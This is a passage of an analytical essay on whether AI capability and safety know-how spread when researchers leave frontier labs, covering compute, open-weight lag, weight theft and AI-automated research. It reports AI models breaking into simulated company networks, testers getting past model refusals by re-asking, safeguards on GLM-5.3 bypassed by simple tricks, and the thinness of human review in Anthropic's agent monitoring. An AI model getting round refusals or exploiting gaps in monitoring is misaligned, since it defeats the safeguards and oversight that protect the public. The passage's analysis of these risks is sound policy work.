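The most capable models are mostly closed, and findings about weaker models may not apply to them. If Amodei is right that studying the models of 2023 revealed little about today's dangers, outsiders who work on models a year or two behind the frontier could miss the faults that matter most.

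Independent groups are also limited by computing power, because they can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model and see where a fault comes from. Safety researchers who leave a frontier laboratory can join a small organisation, which gives them independence but worse access. They can join another frontier laboratory, as Leike did, and keep the access but work among people with similar methods. Or they can help found a company that trains its own frontier models, which gives them both independence and access but adds another competitor to the race.

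Independent researchers could disagree with the laboratories without building a rival laboratory if they could examine the best models in depth, had enough computing power to run their own experiments, and were free to publish the results.

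## Whether capability spreads when researchers leave

A researcher who resigns from a frontier laboratory has to leave its chips, data and model weights behind. She keeps her know-how, but it is most useful to someone who can already afford to train a large model. This limits how much dangerous capability a resignation can spread. Hacking skill, the best-measured dangerous capability, has also reached the public through open-weight models, regardless of resignations.

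### What people can carry

Much of the know-how that researchers take with them is knowledge of what failed. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to fix a problem in training, only one works, and a serious trial of each costs $50 million. A laboratory that starts from nothing will need 5.5 trials on average. If it hires someone who knows which one works, it will need only one. She saves the laboratory about $225 million without copying any files, but it still has to spend $50 million on the trial and much more to train the finished model.

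Better methods can replace a surprising amount of computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and scores 126 on this index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took just over a quarter as many and scores 148. OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 11 times as many calculations as Kimi K2.5 and came out less than six months earlier, but it scores only two points higher, at 150.

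These are rough estimates, and Epoch labels the one for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot could also have learned from published papers and rivals' products, so the comparison can't show how much people who change jobs contribute. But it does suggest that a new laboratory with the right knowledge could build a strong model with far fewer than the 10²⁶ calculations at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply, since Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of that number.

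### Who owns the chips

The 29 neolabs in The Economist's count raised $23 billion in two years. Alphabet alone reported $52.5 billion in capital spending for 2024, much of it on servers and data centres. If the neolabs' total includes Safe Superintelligence's $8 billion, the other 28 raised an average of about $540 million each. Since a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, a typical neolab could perhaps afford one attempt, with little left for salaries.

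Discovery Loop has about as much relevant expertise as any new company could have. Its founders include Oriol Vinyals, who was a technical lead for Google's Gemini models. Yet it will start with computing power that Google will supply for one year, The Indian Express reported. After that, it will have to pay Google or one of a few other suppliers. Google could use that dependence to insist on safety tests, though as an investor it also gains if the company moves fast.

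Meta already had the chips to train large models. After its Llama 4 models disappointed, it set up a new laboratory in the summer of 2025 and hired researchers from its rivals. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scores 155 on Epoch's index, compared with 156 for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released the same month. Meta's existing staff and data presumably helped too, but the case suggests that capability spreads quickly when experienced people join a company that can already train large models. Researchers' moves to such companies probably deserve more attention than their moves to new start-ups.

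Safety know-how may spread more easily than know-how about training models. Anthropic says that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. In one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* A safety researcher who leaves therefore loses less than a colleague who trains models, provided she can still access a model worth studying.

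### How dispersed the frontier is

The lead in AI looks very unstable. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, but the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that no later model has led for as long as GPT-4.

The seventeen changes of lead are counted by model, so the count rises even when a company overtakes its own model. The first five record-setting reasoning models on Epoch AI's list are o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. The lead changed four times among them but passed between companies only twice, because OpenAI made all of them except Gemini. The seventeen changes could therefore involve very few companies.

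The few companies at the frontier have models of similar capability. Among models released between February and April 2026, OpenAI's best scores 159, Google DeepMind's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, so the gap between OpenAI and Meta amounts to less than four months of progress. The order is also uncertain, since the plausible range for OpenAI's model runs from 156 to 167. All four companies are American, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

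The index can't include a model that nobody outside the lab has tested. Most neolabs have released no commercial product, so one of them could be further along than outsiders know. The established companies also use some models internally before releasing them. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch thinks that for this reason the true gap between closed and open-weight models may be longer than its figures show.

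The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skill separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of two Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also simulated a company network in which a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

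The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did less well on the network, but a full-length attempt cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for the closed models. The testers got round its occasional refusals by asking again. They didn't try hard to get the best out of either model, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. But the simulated network had no defenders, so good results there don't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

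Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later figure from Epoch for GLM-5.2's successor. The table lists this figure with the others.

| Who trails whom | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, earlier estimate | General | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, since January 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
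| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro behind closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 behind closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the gap has widened again. A November 2026 test by A Security, an Israeli company, found no gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws planted in some web applications, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But A Security used the models inside its own hacking system and tested none from Anthropic. The US government's Center for AI Standards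 and Innovation, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

A lag in months is also an incomplete measure, because a model that is only slightly behind on an index may be completely unable to do the thing people are worried about. In December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from the same company, had failed every time.

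Defenders can use the delay before a capability spreads if they know it's coming. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3 had similar abilities about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts.

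Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer. The Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, who finds it "very suspicious timing" that American companies want to slow frontier AI development just as cheaper Chinese models undercut them, though she also thinks their safety worries are real. AISI has no competing models to protect, and its figures support the basic claim that open-weight models follow frontier models within months.

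Open-weight releases put a rough limit on how much a resignation can spread a capability. If researchers leave and need a year to rebuild an ability that will be free to download in seven months, they have hardly spread it. The limit disappears if developers of open-weight models hold the ability back, as Moonshot did with advanced hacking skills in Kimi 3.1. The ability could then spread mainly through people who know how to build it.

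### Whether more laboratories are easier to rob

Researchers who leave a lab have to leave its model weights behind, but a thief can copy them. Forethought thinks a single Western project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target, and that serious attacks might come before the project's defences were ready.

One reader of Forethought's note doubted that early attacks would matter much, because models stolen early would be weaker. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the note, replied that she wasn't confident strong security would be in place before the models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

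The same reader thought a merger would leave attackers fewer openings, since there would be one set of software to check instead of three. Hadshar gave the example of a government merging three laboratories of 100 employees each in order to beat China. It might expand the project to 1,000 people, giving an attacker more than three times as many employees to bribe or trick. That is a fair point about mergers, but it doesn't support splitting laboratories. Splitting a laboratory of 300 people into three of 100 triples the number of security systems without reducing the number of people.

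Another reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more projects mean more people who could leak secrets or spy. Hadshar answered that each project needs to be secure enough, but not necessarily as secure as a single project could be. She expected that the US government could protect two to five projects to level 4, and perhaps level 5, on a five-level security scale. Level 5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

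Both of them seem to have a point, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. If two laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen and a newcomer has a 40 per cent chance, the chance of at least one theft is 46 per cent. If the newcomer improves its security to match the others, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Most of the risk comes from the weakest laboratory, so better security there reduces the risk most. But a dozen laboratories is already far more than the five Hadshar thought the government could protect, so a new one might get no help. Its weak security matters less while its model is no better than those anyone can download.

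Hadshar also expected a merger to protect better against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the skill to overcome stronger defences. A split that produced a poorly defended newcomer would presumably help criminals and smaller states more than China, because China may already be able to steal from the established laboratories.

AI is also making break-ins cheaper. AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Models had to take control of the company's research computers, and AISI hadn't planted a route for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

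AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. Zero Energy also kept everything on its own premises, whereas most neolabs probably rent their computers. A neolab that rents Google's machines also gets some of Google's security. This may protect a weak newcomer better than its own security would, but a breach at one supplier could expose several laboratories at once.

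### If AI systems do the research

The value of researchers' know-how depends on people doing the research, and people already do less of it. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of it, doing large parts under close direction.

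To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it.

A model that rates its own family's work could be too generous, or make the same mistake in both steps. Anthropic also had an interest in a high figure, which supports its warnings and might impress investors. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company repeated its plan to embed outside evaluators when it published the figure. The evaluators could rate a sample of the tasks themselves, which would be a better check than another estimate from Claude.

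Even if the figure is right, the speedup in research may differ from 26 per cent. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74 per cent of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks could increase the speedup, but the time people spend checking its work would reduce it.

Automation should make departures matter less if computing power can replace people. Economists often describe output as *L*ᵃ × *C*¹⁻ᵃ, where *L* is the number of staff, *C* is computing power, and *a* is how much the staff matter. Suppose a third of a laboratory's researchers leave and start a company with 5 per cent as much computing power as the laboratory, which keeps all of its own.

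| How much staff matter (*a*) | Old laboratory's output after the split | New company's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% of what it was | 13% of what the old laboratory's was |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6% |

As *a* falls, the departures barely affect the old laboratory, and the people who left achieve less than half as much. Part of the reason may be that a researcher who resigns can't take the laboratory's AI agents with her. By Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August.

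But the formula assumes that enough computing power can make up for any shortage of people, and some people may be much harder to replace than others. Vinyals says AI models are not yet "super strong" at coming up with new ideas to try. If that remains true while everything else gets cheaper, the few people with good ideas will become more valuable, and a small group could do work that used to take hundreds of people. Discovery Loop is betting that a few people using its system could out-invent the largest laboratories. Founders can also rent AI agents from the companies they left, or run open-weight models that nobody can take away from them.

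The people who check the agents may also be hard to replace. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious to humans. If the few employees who can judge those cases resigned together, research might continue without slowing down, with nobody competent left to stop it.

At 26 per cent, a laboratory still depends heavily on its staff, and a senior researcher can take a good deal of value to a competitor. If AI systems eventually do nearly all of the research, security will matter more than staff turnover, because a thief who copies the weights will have the systems that do most of the work, though he would still need enough chips to run them.
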